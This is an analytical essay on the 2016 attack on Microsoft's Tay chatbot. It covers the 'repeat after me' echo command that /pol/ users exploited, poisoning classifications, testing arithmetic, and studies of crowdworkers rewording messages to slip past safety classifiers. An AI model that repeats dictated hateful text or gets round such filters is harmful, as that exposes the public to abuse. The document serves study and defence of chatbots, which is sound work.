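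The number of tweets left on Tay's account gives a weak indication of how many Microsoft removed. Neff and Nagy put it at about 93,000 at the end of April, some 3,000 fewer than on the night of the shutdown. If the difference consists of deleted posts, Microsoft removed about 3 per cent of Tay's tweets. But both totals are rounded, and Tay had posted more tweets during its accidental return. The 3 per cent figure is also hard to reconcile with TechRadar's impression that the vast majority of the tweets had gone.

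Only Microsoft could establish whether an offensive reply came from a rule, a line in the original data or another user's message. It had said it would keep conversations for up to a year, so its engineers could presumably have traced such replies in the spring of 2016. If they did, the company hasn't published the results.

### A defect that one person could find

If the echo command was the main weakness, calling the incident a "coordinated attack" explains the scale of the damage much better than its cause. An echo command works for the first person who tries it, so a tester could have found it by typing one phrase, or by reading the list of Tay's rules if Microsoft had kept one. A single tester would miss a weakness that needs a crowd, for example if a bot changed its opinions only after thousands of people had told it the same thing.

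The crowd still made a great difference. Its members made a very large number of haphazard attempts, one of which happened to use the right phrase. They spread the method, thought of things to dictate that a lone prankster might not have, and drew the press's attention to the results. Without them, the command might have gone unnoticed for weeks, until a user got Tay to swear and told a few friends. The bug would still have embarrassed Microsoft, but the company would probably have had time to fix it.

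Thomas objected to Lee's apology on these grounds. He took Lee's admission of an oversight to mean that Microsoft hadn't done enough testing against trolls. He thought the failure came earlier, in quality assurance, because a team that checks its software properly removes features it doesn't intend to release. He also wondered whether a research group, rather than a product division, had any dedicated quality assurance engineers, though he had no evidence about how the group was staffed.

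Ottenheimer compared Tay to a shop's card terminal that still accepts the cards its makers used for testing. He called the command a "backdoor", though he admitted using the word loosely. A backdoor is usually a hidden way in, left for someone's private use, and nothing suggests that anyone at Microsoft meant to get past Tay's safeguards. Thomas's explanation, that the engineers overlooked the command, fits the evidence at least as well. Both men assumed that nobody wanted the command in the finished product. If the designers did want it, as part of Tay's playful manner, ordinary quality assurance wouldn't have been enough, because somebody would also have had to ask what a malicious user would do with it.

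Microsoft's statements fit a specific defect fairly well. Lee wrote of "a vulnerability", in the singular, and eWeek reported that the company was working on a fix. Another spokesperson referred to the abuse of Tay's "commenting skills", which could mean the echo command, the picture captions or almost anything else the bot did. Microsoft may have been sensibly vague to avoid advertising a flaw it hadn't yet repaired. The vagueness also suited the company, because an attack by organised racists seems less like Microsoft's fault than a flaw in a command anyone could have tried.

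### Tay in the catalogues of attacks

Security specialists have often classified the attack on Tay as *data poisoning*, which means feeding a learning system input chosen to corrupt what it learns. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The ATLAS entry on Tay, as reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, names 4chan users as the attackers. It states that conversations could directly influence Tay's machine learning, and that a "coordinated attack" eventually led Tay to generate inflammatory content. "Coordinated attack" is Microsoft's phrase, and MITRE and Microsoft have worked on ATLAS together (MITRE, 2023), so the entry isn't independent support for that description.

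The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a similar classification in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). They give Tay as their first example of a real-world poisoning attack and write that the bot "was updated in real-time based on user interactions". Their account is very short and doesn't mention the echo command. They cite a report on data poisoning by the security firm Nisos for their facts, rather than any examination of Tay's tweets or code.

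According to Vassilev and colleagues, a poisoner needs some control over how the system trains. Their other examples meet this condition better than Tay does. Attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to corrupt its spam filter so that it would let their later messages through. They gained nothing until the filter had learned from those emails. The people who dictated slurs to Tay got what they wanted within seconds, and would have got it even if Tay had been unable to learn. The same taxonomy has a category for "direct prompting" attacks, in which users get a forbidden result through what they type to the system. That category is closer to what happened on /pol/, though it is meant for modern language models, not a scripted rule.

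An engineer who treats Tay as a case of data poisoning will check what the next bot learns from its users, and may switch learning off before launch. Both are reasonable precautions for any chatbot that learns in public, but neither would remove a command that makes the bot repeat what a user types.

The AI Incident Database classifies the same episode as exposure to toxic content, caused by the AI and "unintentional". A program assigned these labels, so they are little evidence of anyone's considered view. They fit Microsoft's position well enough, since the company meant no harm, but MITRE's entry is about users who did. Reading only one of the two catalogues would give a rather one-sided picture of the case.

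### How organised was the crowd?

Walker didn't believe the trolling was coordinated, though he allowed that some of the trolls might have been working together. He quoted a Twitter user's remark that nobody needs to coordinate to post silly things at a chatbot. He thought outsiders constantly mistake the spontaneous habits of a subculture for a conspiracy, and that Microsoft had done the same.

In *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump*, Hine, Onaolapo and colleagues (2016) measured some aspects of how /pol/ users behave when they turn on a target. They collected more than 8 million posts from the board, starting on 30 June 2016. That was three months after Tay, so the data can show the users' general habits but not what they did in March.

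They studied what users call raids, which are attempts to disrupt the community on another site by flooding it with content rather than by overloading its servers. They call raids "semi-organized". Somebody posts a link to a target, perhaps with the words "you know what to do", and other users start harassing it. The instruction is vague partly because openly calling for a raid breaks 4chan's rules and can get a user banned. Users then collect screenshots of the target's reaction in the thread and share fake accounts there. This closely matches what Thomas saw in the threads about Tay, except that by 16:55 the users also had exact instructions.

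The design of the site encourages such behaviour even without leaders. 4chan has no "like" button, so users get recognition only when somebody replies, and Hine and colleagues found that 57 per cent of posts on /pol/ never received a direct reply. They suggest that this may push people towards more inflammatory posts. A picture of a Microsoft product praising Hitler would very likely have drawn replies. The board's users also often saved things that might disappear, and a service for saving copies of web pages was among the four sites they linked to most.

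Whoever posted the instructions signed them with a *tripcode*, a password-generated mark that lets readers recognise posts by the same person. In the later data, fewer than 2 per cent of posts on /pol/ carried one. Perhaps this person wanted credit, which would be a personal motive rather than a sign of a plan.

Nobody has counted how many people took part in the attack on Tay, but later figures from /pol/ give some idea of how many people posted in a thread. A typical thread had about five different posters, while threads that stayed active long enough to reach the site's limit had a median of 134. These figures exclude anyone who read the instructions and went to Twitter without posting on the board.

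To look for raids on a larger scale, Hine and colleagues compared the timing of comments on 19,568 YouTube videos with the timing of posts in the /pol/ threads that linked to them. For 14 per cent of the videos, commenting peaked while the thread was active. Those peaks could simply reflect interest in a topical video, but the more hateful comments a video received while the thread was active, the more closely the timing of comments and posts tended to match. The timing also matched closely for videos that shared many commenters with another video, as one would expect if the same accounts took part in several raids. The researchers considered this good evidence that raids happened, but they didn't claim they could identify individual raids.

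The same study describes a campaign that largely failed. In September 2016, a thread on /pol/ proposed "Operation Google", in which users would replace racist slurs with the names of technology companies to confuse new tools against online abuse. Use of the word "Google" on the board rose to more than five times its normal rate, then fell back within about four days. The effect on Twitter was tiny, with the campaign's most popular hashtag appearing in 5 of about 3 million sampled tweets on its busiest day. The sample covered 1 per cent of public tweets, so the true number was probably around 500.

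Microsoft's phrase is therefore fair if it means that many people copied a published method, but misleading if it implies planning or command. It doesn't fit the first six hours at all. The comparison with Operation Google suggests that organisation wasn't what made the crowd dangerous to Tay. For Operation Google to succeed in September, the crowd would have had to persuade large numbers of people to change how they wrote and keep it up for weeks. In March each member only had to type a single line, and Tay published the result from a verified account with tens of thousands of followers.

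## Could Microsoft have foreseen the attack?

Lee took responsibility for "not seeing this possibility ahead of time" without saying which possibility he meant. Microsoft may not have expected hostile users at all. It may have expected them, but not that they would try to make Tay post offensive text. Or it may have missed only that the words "repeat after me" would let them do it. Microsoft could have foreseen the users and their aim but not the command, so the evidence for each should be examined separately.

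### Hostile users on Twitter

One of the earliest criticisms came from Sinders (2016), a researcher who tested and designed chatbot software. In *Microsoft's Tay is an Example of Bad Design*, published on 24 March, the day before Microsoft's apology, she called it a large oversight to put a chatbot on a site with "a whole history of harassment, especially against women". She thought that assuming users would only be polite was a gross mistake anywhere, and worse on Twitter.

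She wrote that people push at a new device to see where it breaks, much as video game players run into walls looking for glitches. Her argument doesn't depend on any of those people being racist, and it describes the first afternoon on /pol/ well. Microsoft had built Tay for 19-year-olds, so even a designer who couldn't imagine a neo-Nazi could have imagined a bored user of that age trying to break it.

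Sinders also complained that Microsoft had written special replies about Eric Garner but none about Gamergate. She was probably wrong about Gamergate, since other observers saw Tay give a fixed reply about it. New America quotes Zoe Quinn, whom Tay insulted anyway, as saying that designers in 2016 should be asking "how could this be used to hurt someone".

Microsoft foresaw that some users would be hostile. Lee said it had prepared for many types of abuse, and Lili Cheng expected Tay to offend somebody. Motherboard found Lee's claim confusing, because abuse was already the overwhelming problem on Twitter and it was hard to see what else Microsoft could have prepared for. Perhaps the team had prepared Tay to stay polite when people were rude to it, but that would do little to stop a user who wanted Tay to be rude to somebody else.

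### Earlier systems that users had turned

The closest precedent is a Coca-Cola advertising campaign from February 2015, thirteen months before Tay. The company invited Twitter users to reply to negative tweets with the hashtag #MakeItHappy. An automated system then turned the words of each negative tweet into a cheerful picture made of text characters and posted it from Coca-Cola's account. The Daily Edge wrote that people could make Coca-Cola reproduce any statement, "albeit in the shape of a balloon animal, or a heart".

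The news site Gawker noticed that Coca-Cola's account had posted the "fourteen words", the white supremacist slogan, in the shape of a dog. Gawker then set up a bot called @MeinCoke, which tweeted lines from Hitler's *Mein Kampf* and replied to them with the hashtag. Coca-Cola's account republished several passages, according to a Washington Post article that NDTV carried. The Drum's *Coca-Cola scraps #MakeItHappy Twitter promo following Gawker hijack* (2015) reported that this went on for several hours before the company's social media team noticed. Mediaite's *Coke Ends #MakeItHappy Campaign After Gawker’s Hitler Trolling* reported that Coca-Cola ended the campaign and issued a statement scolding Gawker.

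The Coca-Cola case already had nearly everything that mattered about Tay's echo command: a company's public account, a program that posted strangers' words without anybody reading them, and people who found it funny to supply Hitler's words. A user later got Tay to repeat the same slogan. Coca-Cola's system didn't learn anything, so nobody could blame its output on what users had taught it. Derek Mead of Motherboard remembered the case at once. In a passage that Ftrain's *Meet Tay* quotes, he wrote that nearly every big corporate outreach effort online ends up trolled, and asked whether readers remembered "the Coca-Cola Hitler moment".

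One difference between the two cases helps Microsoft. Copying was the advertised purpose of Coca-Cola's system, so anybody could see how to misuse it, whereas Microsoft hadn't told the public about Tay's command and may have forgotten it was there. Coca-Cola had also asked for unpleasant tweets. The Jewish news agency JTA thought Gawker hadn't taken the time to understand the campaign, which was meant to turn hateful messages into something nicer. Coca-Cola's designers had therefore expected hateful input, but they seem to have missed how it would look when their own account posted it.

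Anthony Garvan's game *Bot or Not?* (2014) is a weaker precedent than it first appears. Players had to guess whether their partner was a person or a bot, and the bot reused phrases from earlier conversations. After the game became popular on Reddit, a handful of players worked this out and fed the bot racist messages. Garvan found out after the excitement had died down, when he tried the game himself and the bot answered his hello with a racial slur. He removed the slurs and changed the game so that it mildly teased anyone who tried to put them back.

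Garvan's bot failed because it learned from its players, but the role of learning in Tay's worst posts is disputed. He also didn't tell the story until 24 March 2016, when Tay was already offline. His players had discussed the trick in public comments, but a Microsoft engineer would have had to search for those comments. The episode strongly suggests that a few people can corrupt a bot that reuses what they say, but it is poor evidence that Microsoft knew this.

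SmarterChild, an early chatbot, already repeated users' words to keep conversations going, according to Fortune (2016). In a private chat, the user just sees his own words come back, but on Twitter the same reply is a public statement by the bot's owner. A designer who carried the habit over to Twitter without thinking could easily have missed this difference.

### The habits of independent bot-makers

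Artists and programmers had been making Twitter bots for fun for years before Tay, and some had worked out ways to keep them decent. Darius Kazemi, who made his first in 2012, got tired of copying his list of forbidden words from one bot to the next. In September 2013, two and a half years before Tay's launch, he published it as *wordfilter*, a free tool that other programmers could install with a single command. It addressed the most obvious part of Tay's problem, though Kazemi admitted in *New npm package for bot-makers* (2013) that no filter is perfect. His rule of thumb was that his bots shouldn't say anything he wouldn't say himself.

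Other bot-makers described their methods to the journalist Sarah Jeong just after Tay's shutdown. Rob Dubbin ran Olivia Taters, a bot that, like Tay, talked like a teenage girl. It replied only to people who followed it and had therefore agreed to hear from a robot. Dubbin, as quoted by Boing Boing (2016), said he had to keep adjusting the bot because it kept producing offensive tweets that got past his filter. He also deleted bad tweets by hand. Parker Higgins (2016) recounts in *Making ethical bots, over at Motherboard* that he wanted to make a bot from old sheet music digitised by the New York Public Library, but dropped the idea because much of the music was extremely racist.

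*What does it mean to build bots ethically?* (Rosenberg, 2016) quotes with approval Kazemi's view that Tay's makers should have run the bot a million times in a day, skimmed the results and redesigned whatever they didn't like. Such testing might well have turned up something like the sentence about Ricky Gervais, which Tay put together by itself. But it wouldn't have exposed the echo command unless some of the test messages used the right phrase and dictated something vile, because the command only repeated what it was given.

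Many of the bot-makers' habits guard against a bot's own accidents. Kazemi's bot Two Headlines swapped the subjects of news headlines to make jokes, and Allison Parrish's @everyword tweeted English words one at a time. Strangers couldn't tell either bot what to post. The bots' makers knew a great deal about embarrassing output and probably rather less about crowds that deliberately try to produce it. Even so, a word filter can block a slur whether it came up by accident or a user prompted it, and a bot that replies only to its followers annoys fewer people.

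Parrish, an experienced bot-maker, wrote in a comment reproduced by the newsletter Exolymph that there were "YEARS of precedents" and that even the least experienced bot-maker understood the issues better than Tay's team. She had blocked Tay on launch day, before the worst posts, because it replied to her uninvited after she shared a tweet that mentioned it. She was objecting to a nuisance at that point and didn't claim to have predicted the slurs, but she had quickly found a fault in how Tay treated people who hadn't asked to talk to it.

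### What people thought they could do with Tay

Microsoft's advertising gave users a reason to try attacking Tay. Neff and Nagy studied what people said about Tay to learn how users imagine and deal with a new technology. They argue that Tay's collapse can be understood only through *symbiotic agency*, by which they mean roughly that the bot's behaviour came from people and program acting together. They also use the term *imagined affordance* for something users believe a technology will let them do, whether or not its makers intended it.

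For Tay, the most important of these beliefs was that users could teach it. Microsoft had said so in its slogan. Someone who reads that a bot gets smarter the more people chat with it may reasonably wonder whether it can also get nastier, and the quickest way to find out is to try. People act on what they believe about a product, so how much Tay actually learned doesn't matter here. Microsoft could have predicted these attempts from its own publicity, without knowing anything about 4chan.

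The idea that a bot's behaviour comes partly from its users can be used to spread the blame so widely that nobody has much of it. Users who chose to type slurs are responsible for doing so. But if users help shape a bot's behaviour, its makers have all the more reason to ask, before releasing it, what those users will do.

### The argument from learning software

Three computer ethicists, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), make the fullest academic case against Microsoft in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*. They start from their own earlier warnings. In 2008 they wrote that designers of programs that learn must take great care, and that buyers, trainers and anyone who deploys such a program share the responsibility. They argued that not knowing how the program would eventually behave excused none of these people and was itself an ethical lapse. In 2011 they added that the gains from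 letting a program modify itself did not justify "the enormous risks", especially when its developer poorly understood the process. They preferred programs to be "boringly predictable".

They then apply this to Tay using the term *learning software*, which they define as any software that changes its program in response to its interactions. Ordinary software has fixed code, which somebody understands well enough to trace and repair the errors users report. Learning software often changes inside a neural network that its developers can't easily interpret, so they can't be confident about how it will behave. Miller and colleagues conclude that it "always has this sort of vulnerability", and that even if Microsoft didn't foresee this particular risk, it should have expected Tay might do something unforeseen. They adapt the legal maxim about ignorance of the law to say that ignorance of a program's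 future behaviour is no excuse either.

From this they draw four imperatives for software that learns from the public:

- Developers must control the environment in which it first learns, so that good influences accumulate and bad ones stay isolated. They suggest volunteers and regulated input.
- Law and regulation must protect the public. Something like the review boards that approve university research on human subjects should examine these systems, partly because people who never agreed to take part may suffer the consequences.
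- Developers must be unusually open and humble about what they don't know of the system's behaviour.
- They must add safeguards beyond those for ordinary software, with more testing, more filtering and longer lead times before anyone outside the project feels the effects.

The diagnosis fits Tay badly if users dictated most of the worst posts through a fixed rule. A command that makes the software repeat whatever follows a certain phrase doesn't change as the software learns. An engineer can find it, explain it and delete it, as the three authors say of ordinary software. They never mention the command, and write of people "teaching" Tay objectionable speech. Much the same thing happened to Coca-Cola's system, which didn't learn at all. The weakness that did most of the damage would then be one that learning software doesn't always have.

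Their claim about surprises is true but too general to help much, since most complicated programs sometimes do things their developers didn't expect. A team that keeps this in mind may be more cautious about releasing a bot, but still won't know what to type into it when testing it. Neither of the warnings they quote from 2008 and 2011 mentions users who deliberately corrupt a program.

The maxim about ignorance concerns responsibility, not foresight. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite that nobody could have predicted. Miller and colleagues make a good case that Microsoft was responsible for whatever Tay posted, and Lee had already accepted that it was. Their title promises a case that Microsoft should have seen the attack coming. That case needs evidence of what people knew in March 2016, and the Coca-Cola episode provides more of it than their paper does.

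These objections weaken the reasoning behind the imperatives more than the imperatives themselves. Outside review and a longer wait before public release would be sensible for a bot with a hidden command, whether or not it learned. The point about people who never agreed to take part also holds, and Zoe Quinn was one of them.

### Could people have checked the tweets?

Miller and colleagues call human monitoring during the first 24 hours "a minimum level of appropriate professional behavior" and say it would have kept the public from seeing any of the offensive posts. That would be true only if someone approved each tweet before it went out.

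Tay averaged 100 tweets a minute. A reviewer who spends five seconds on each tweet gets through 12 a minute, so Microsoft would have needed nine people reading at any one time to keep up, with others to relieve them. The reading would have taken about 133 hours in all, which would have been a trivial expense for Microsoft.

Speed is a bigger difficulty than cost. Nine reviewers can read 108 tweets a minute, which leaves almost no spare capacity when traffic rises. If Tay's output had doubled for ten minutes, they would have fallen 920 tweets behind. The last person in the queue would have waited more than eight minutes for a reply, and the reviewers would have needed nearly two hours of average traffic to catch up. Five seconds a tweet is also optimistic, because reviewers would sometimes need to read the question as well as the reply. "It was made up" seems harmless unless one knows that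 the question was about the Holocaust. At ten seconds a tweet, the job takes seventeen people.

The AI expert Azeem Azhar, quoted by Fortune, suggested moderating Tay by hand for the first few days, even if the replies came more slowly. But companies use chatbots largely to avoid this kind of labour. *Tay is you* (Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, 2019) explains that firms developed them because their staff can't hold thousands or millions of personal conversations. Tay answered within a second, and pausing for several minutes would have made it a duller product. Microsoft could also have made Tay talk less. Two reviewers spending five seconds on each tweet could have handled 24 tweets a minute, about a quarter of what Tay posted.

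Reviewers would not have caught every offensive tweet, because tired people make mistakes. Suppose 3,000 of Tay's tweets were offensive, roughly the number that seem to have disappeared from its account. If reviewers had missed one in a hundred, 30 would still have gone out, and a single screenshot is enough for a news story. That would have been far better than 3,000, but the claim that the public would have seen none is too strong.

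Miller and colleagues are more persuasive about how review would have affected the attackers. People who couldn't see whether they had succeeded would probably have thought Tay was immune and lost interest. For /pol/ users, the published result was the reward, so withholding it would have removed much of their reason to continue.

MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) listed human moderation among the "obvious fixes" and objected that none of them addressed the root problem, Tay's lack of understanding. That is a fair criticism of a word list but an odd one of human moderators, who understand what they read.

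Monitoring a random sample of tweets would have taken much less work, and although it would have let the first offensive ones through, it would have caught the problem soon afterwards. If 3 per cent of the tweets were offensive, one person reading 12 sampled tweets a minute would have found one about every three minutes. If the share was a tenth of that, finding one would have taken about half an hour on average. Nobody outside Microsoft knows whether anyone was doing this. Miller and colleagues point out that it isn't clear whether Microsoft shut Tay down because of the tweets or because of the outcry over them.

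### Hindsight and the missing command

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. This is a serious objection to the claim that Microsoft could have foreseen the attack, because most of the confident criticism dates from after the shutdown. The early articles by Vanian and BuzzFeed News treated Tay as light entertainment. Bots that never cause a scandal are also easy to forget. SmarterChild, for example, repeated its users' words without becoming known for racism. Microsoft also had XiaoIce's good record to reassure it.

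In Popular Science's *Here’s How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot*, Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who ran a Twitter bot that painted pictures, said that people could get most reply bots to post inflammatory text and that the owner couldn't control it. This makes Microsoft look less unusual, but if the weakness was that common, it should also have been easier to foresee.

Lee's defence was that a company can't predict every misuse without trials in public, and the experience of Kazemi, one of his critics, supports it. In a discussion that Autostraddle published in April 2016, Kazemi said he hadn't expected to need a filter for Two Headlines, because professional news sites don't print slurs. He then noticed that some of the bot's fans particularly liked headlines that put a man in a dress, a joke he considered transphobic, so he wrote a filter that guessed the sex of each name and removed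 such jokes. Kazemi was among the most careful bot-makers and still needed the public to show him the problem, though his bot was small and he was watching it.

A fair way to allow for hindsight is to ignore everything written after the launch. That still leaves the Coca-Cola episode, Kazemi's filter, Twitter's record of harassment and Microsoft's own fixed replies. Model View Culture's *Artificial Intelligence and the Virtual/IRL Divide* adds that XiaoIce's team had installed measures to screen out objectionable material, so Microsoft had met the general problem before. The company therefore could and should have foreseen that users would try to make Tay post offensive text. Ben Brown, who ran a bot company, guessed in a passage quoted by Ftrain that the clever people at Microsoft never imagined this "in a million years". If he was right, they had overlooked a well-publicised example from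 the year before.

The evidence does not support the same conclusion about the command. No known pre-launch warning mentions it, and a crowd trying to provoke Tay found it only by accident, after almost six hours. An outsider could hardly have predicted that those particular words would work.

Microsoft's engineers were in a different position, because the command was in their own program. Smerity called the repetition of users' phrases "a trivial attack vector", and it was an easy way in for someone who knew Tay had the feature. Anyone who had added it on purpose only had to think of Coca-Cola's dog to see the risk. Even if everyone had forgotten the feature, a rule that posts users' own words is a natural thing to look for when you expect users to supply offensive ones.

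## Why do tests with cooperative users not predict an organised hostile crowd?

Lee never said how many conversations people had with Tay before its release, but Microsoft would have learned little about /pol/ from even a very large number. A hostile crowd types different things than cooperative users do, and makes more attempts. Its members copy what works, reword what doesn't, and enjoy the replies that a tester would report as faults. Rough arithmetic shows how a bot can do very well in testing and still fail badly at launch.

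### The inputs a test samples

An *operational profile* is the set of inputs a system receives in real use and how often each occurs. The software engineer John Musa set out the idea in 1993. StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* illustrates it with a telephone service called Fone Follower, whose operations include entering a phone number, processing a fax call and auditing part of the number database. Once engineers know how often customers will use each operation, they can test the operations in the same proportions. The failure rate in the test is then a fair estimate of the failure rate in service.

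A test's estimate of how a chatbot will behave holds only for the mix of messages the engineers sampled. When friendly 20-year-olds test a chatbot, most of their messages will be greetings, jokes and questions about music. In messages from a /pol/ crowd, Hitler comes up constantly. A test can accurately predict how the bot will respond to the friendly users without giving any information about how it will respond to the crowd. The estimate also assumes that the bot won't change after the test, which may not be true of one that learns from its users.

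Even when the test profile matches real use, a bot that passes every test may still fail later. Suppose a hypothetical bot completes 10,000 test exchanges, each with one message and one reply, without saying anything offensive. If every exchange independently has a probability p of going wrong, the chance that n exchanges all go well is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives almost exactly 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*.

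For 10,000 exchanges, 3/n is 0.03 per cent. If the true failure rate were higher than that, the test would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of producing a failure, so the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is lower. But a rate of 0.03 per cent would still produce about 29 failures in 96,000 exchanges, roughly the number of tweets Tay sent. The 29 is an upper limit, since the true rate might be zero.

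Medical researchers use the rule because a drug trial can easily miss a rare side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no harmful events doesn't show that a treatment never causes them. It recommends asking how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to evidence on drug safety, describes the limit as applying to the patients studied, and notes that researchers can also calculate it for subgroups such as an age group. Testers can do the same for hostile users. If 50 of the 10,000 test exchanges came from people trying to provoke the bot, and it behaved well in all of them, the upper limit on its failure rate for that kind of use is 3/50, or 6 per cent. If nobody tried to provoke it, the test sets no limit for hostile users. The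 bot's failure rate with them could be close to 100 per cent, as it probably was with people who knew Tay's echo command.

The rule also assumes that the exchanges are independent, which they aren't when each tester contributes many of them. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials*, which pools three dental trials in young children, faced a similar problem. Children could receive the varnish more than once, and a child who tolerates it the first time may well tolerate it the next. Because the researchers saw no adverse events, they could not estimate the correlation between results from the same child, so they calculated the upper limit three times, assuming a correlation of zero, one half and one.

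Suppose the 10,000 exchanges came from 200 people who had 50 each. If each person's exchanges all had the same outcome, the test would contain only 200 independent observations. The ceiling on the failure rate would then be 1.5 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent, or 1,440 failures in 96,000 exchanges. If the correlation between one person's exchanges were one half, the ceiling would still be about 0.8 per cent. A company can therefore make its user study look far stronger than it was by reporting the number of messages without the number of people who wrote them.

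### More attempts

A launch also produces many more exchanges than a test, so it is more likely to expose a rare flaw. Suppose that a phrase triggers a hidden command, and that users type it once in every 100,000 exchanges. The chance that it turns up at least once in n exchanges is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is 0.00001. This comes to 9.5 per cent for a test of 10,000 exchanges and 62 per cent for 96,000 public exchanges. Even if testers and the public behaved in the same way, the testers would probably miss the phrase and the public would probably find it.

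To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the phrase, the testers would need about 300,000 exchanges, three times as many as Tay had while it was public. Members of the public who are hunting for weaknesses would also type the phrase more often than the testers do, because they try stranger things. If the public typed it ten times as often, the chance of it appearing in 96,000 exchanges would exceed 99.9 per cent, while the testers' chance of seeing it would still be 9.5 per cent.

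"Repeat after me" may not have been such a rare phrase, however, since it is a normal thing to say to a playful bot. If friendly users type it once in 1,000 exchanges, it would come up about ten times in a test of 10,000, and only about one such test in 22,000 would miss it altogether. But a friendly tester who tells the bot to repeat "i love pizza" sees the command work and has no reason to complain. The failure occurs only when a user gives the command with something vile to repeat, so a test can exercise the fault several times and still record no failures.

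Nobody outside Microsoft knows whether this happened with Tay. The crowd took almost six hours to find the command, which suggests the phrase was fairly rare on Twitter that day. But users may also have typed it earlier without realising what they could do with it.

### Copying

If each user had to find the phrase alone, the bot would produce very few bad tweets, but users can copy it from one another. Suppose somebody finds the phrase and publishes it six hours into the imaginary launch, after about 36,000 exchanges at Tay's average of 100 tweets a minute. Without copying, the phrase would be expected to appear in 0.6 of the remaining 60,000 exchanges. If users copy it in 5 per cent of them, the bot will fail 3,000 times.

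The 5 per cent is an invented figure. The total is similar to the roughly 3,000 tweets that seem to have disappeared from Tay's account, but the similarity is not evidence of how many of those tweets users dictated.

Copying also undermines the formula, because multiplying (1 − p) by itself n times is valid only if p stays the same whatever happened in earlier exchanges. Here, p rises 5,000-fold, from 0.00001 before publication to 0.05 afterwards, because one user's discovery has changed what thousands of other people type.

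If exchanges were independent, the number of failures in a launch would rarely be far from the average. The average for 96,000 exchanges is 0.96, and only about one launch in 13 million would have ten or more failures. When users copy one another, ten or more failures is ordinary. The same bot may have a quiet launch if nobody finds the phrase, or fail thousands of times if somebody finds it early and posts it, so the average is far from the number of failures in most launches. A company also can't infer much from one quiet launch, because there is a 70 per cent chance that nobody types the phrase in the first 36,000 exchanges.

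User studies usually can't show any of this. Researchers tend to keep participants apart so that they don't influence each other's opinions, which is sensible for measuring how many people like the product. But it also stops participants from talking to each other, which made the difference on /pol/. Enlarging the study doesn't help if the extra participants are kept apart too.

### Rewording

A filter reduces the chance that any one hostile message succeeds, but attackers can try again. If a filter stops nine attempts in ten and the attempts are independent, somebody who tries 20 different wordings has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one through.

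Real attempts are not independent, so assuming that they are could overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. A good filter may recognise an idea however a user phrases it, so rewording would not help. But each refusal may also give the attacker a clue about which word to change. Experiments are needed to show how these effects balance.

Three years after Tay, a team mostly at Facebook AI Research ran such an experiment, citing Tay as an example of a chatbot that attackers had brought down. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) started with a classifier, a program that labels messages as offensive or safe. They had trained it on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. On other comments from the same source, it scored a respectable 83.3 out of 100 on F1, a measure that falls when a classifier misses offensive messages or flags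 harmless ones.

They then asked crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online, to write offensive messages that the classifier would label safe. Each worker could win up to five points, which had no cash value, with two tries for each point. The workers averaged 4.56 points, so they nearly always beat a classifier that had just done well on its own test.

The workers didn't need much cunning to beat the classifier. In that first round, 74 per cent of all messages got past it. At that rate, a worker with two independent tries would win a point 93 per cent of the time, and the workers' actual rate was 91 per cent. Persistence is enough to explain the result, though the average could hide some workers who learned a good deal from their first refusal.

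The researchers retrained the classifier on the messages it had misclassified and repeated the exercise. The workers' average fell to 2.56 in the second round and 1.6 in the third, which shows that a developer who collects attacks can make later ones harder. But when the researchers asked workers to continue a conversation instead of writing a message on its own, the average rose to 2.89, because workers could now write messages that were harmful only in context. An encouraging "yes" is harmless by itself, but not when it answers somebody who has asked whether to hurt themselves. Tay's "It was made up" was likewise harmful because of the message it answered.

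Dinan and colleagues also asked a comparison group of workers to write offensive messages with no classifier to beat, and this group is the part of the experiment most relevant to Microsoft's user studies. About 18 per cent of this group's messages contained swear words, against 2.6 per cent in the first round of attacks and 1.2 per cent in the third. The attackers relied more on negation and on figures of speech, such as "snakes hiding in the grass", in which no single word is offensive.

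A classifier trained on the comparison group's ordinary offensive messages scored 88.0 on more messages of that kind, but only 41.8 on the attackers' messages. Adding the last thousand ordinary messages to its training raised its score on ordinary messages from 85.8 to 88.0, but its score on attacks only from 41.7 to 41.8. A classifier trained on attacks did slightly worse on ordinary messages, at 83.7, but much better on attacks, at 67.6.

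The comparison is a little unfair to the first classifier, because a message entered the attack set only if it had already fooled a similar program trained on some of the same data. But real attackers also keep the messages that work. The comparison group was also much closer to a hostile crowd than most user studies, because everybody in it was trying to be offensive, though not to get past a classifier.

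Rewording probably mattered less for Tay than for a bot with a good filter. If the echo command bypassed whatever filtering Microsoft had, as Thomas's theory implies, users had no reason to disguise slurs. If Microsoft's filters had covered the echoed text, the crowd would presumably have switched to wordings that the filters missed.

### What the attackers want

A participant in a user study gets the same payment however the bot behaves. An offensive reply may surprise or upset him, and at most he mentions it in his feedback. The users on /pol/ wanted Tay to post something offensive in public, so one success made up for any number of dull answers. Developers usually measure a bot's average behaviour, but the people who shared screenshots of Tay were interested in its worst tweet.

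Motive also affects who keeps going. Some of the same Facebook researchers studied this, among other things, in a larger experiment, reported in *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021). They told crowdworkers to chat naturally with a bot while trying to goad it into an unsafe reply. They collected 5,784 conversations, with 78,874 messages from people and bots, and had at least three other workers check the labels.

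Workers who went on to do more of these tasks were more successful than the others on their first attempt. The researchers think people who worked out how to trick the bot were more likely to come back. These workers were paid whether or not they succeeded, and no public audience saw their results. The effect would probably be stronger on Twitter, where success was the only reward, because bored users would leave and successful ones would stay.

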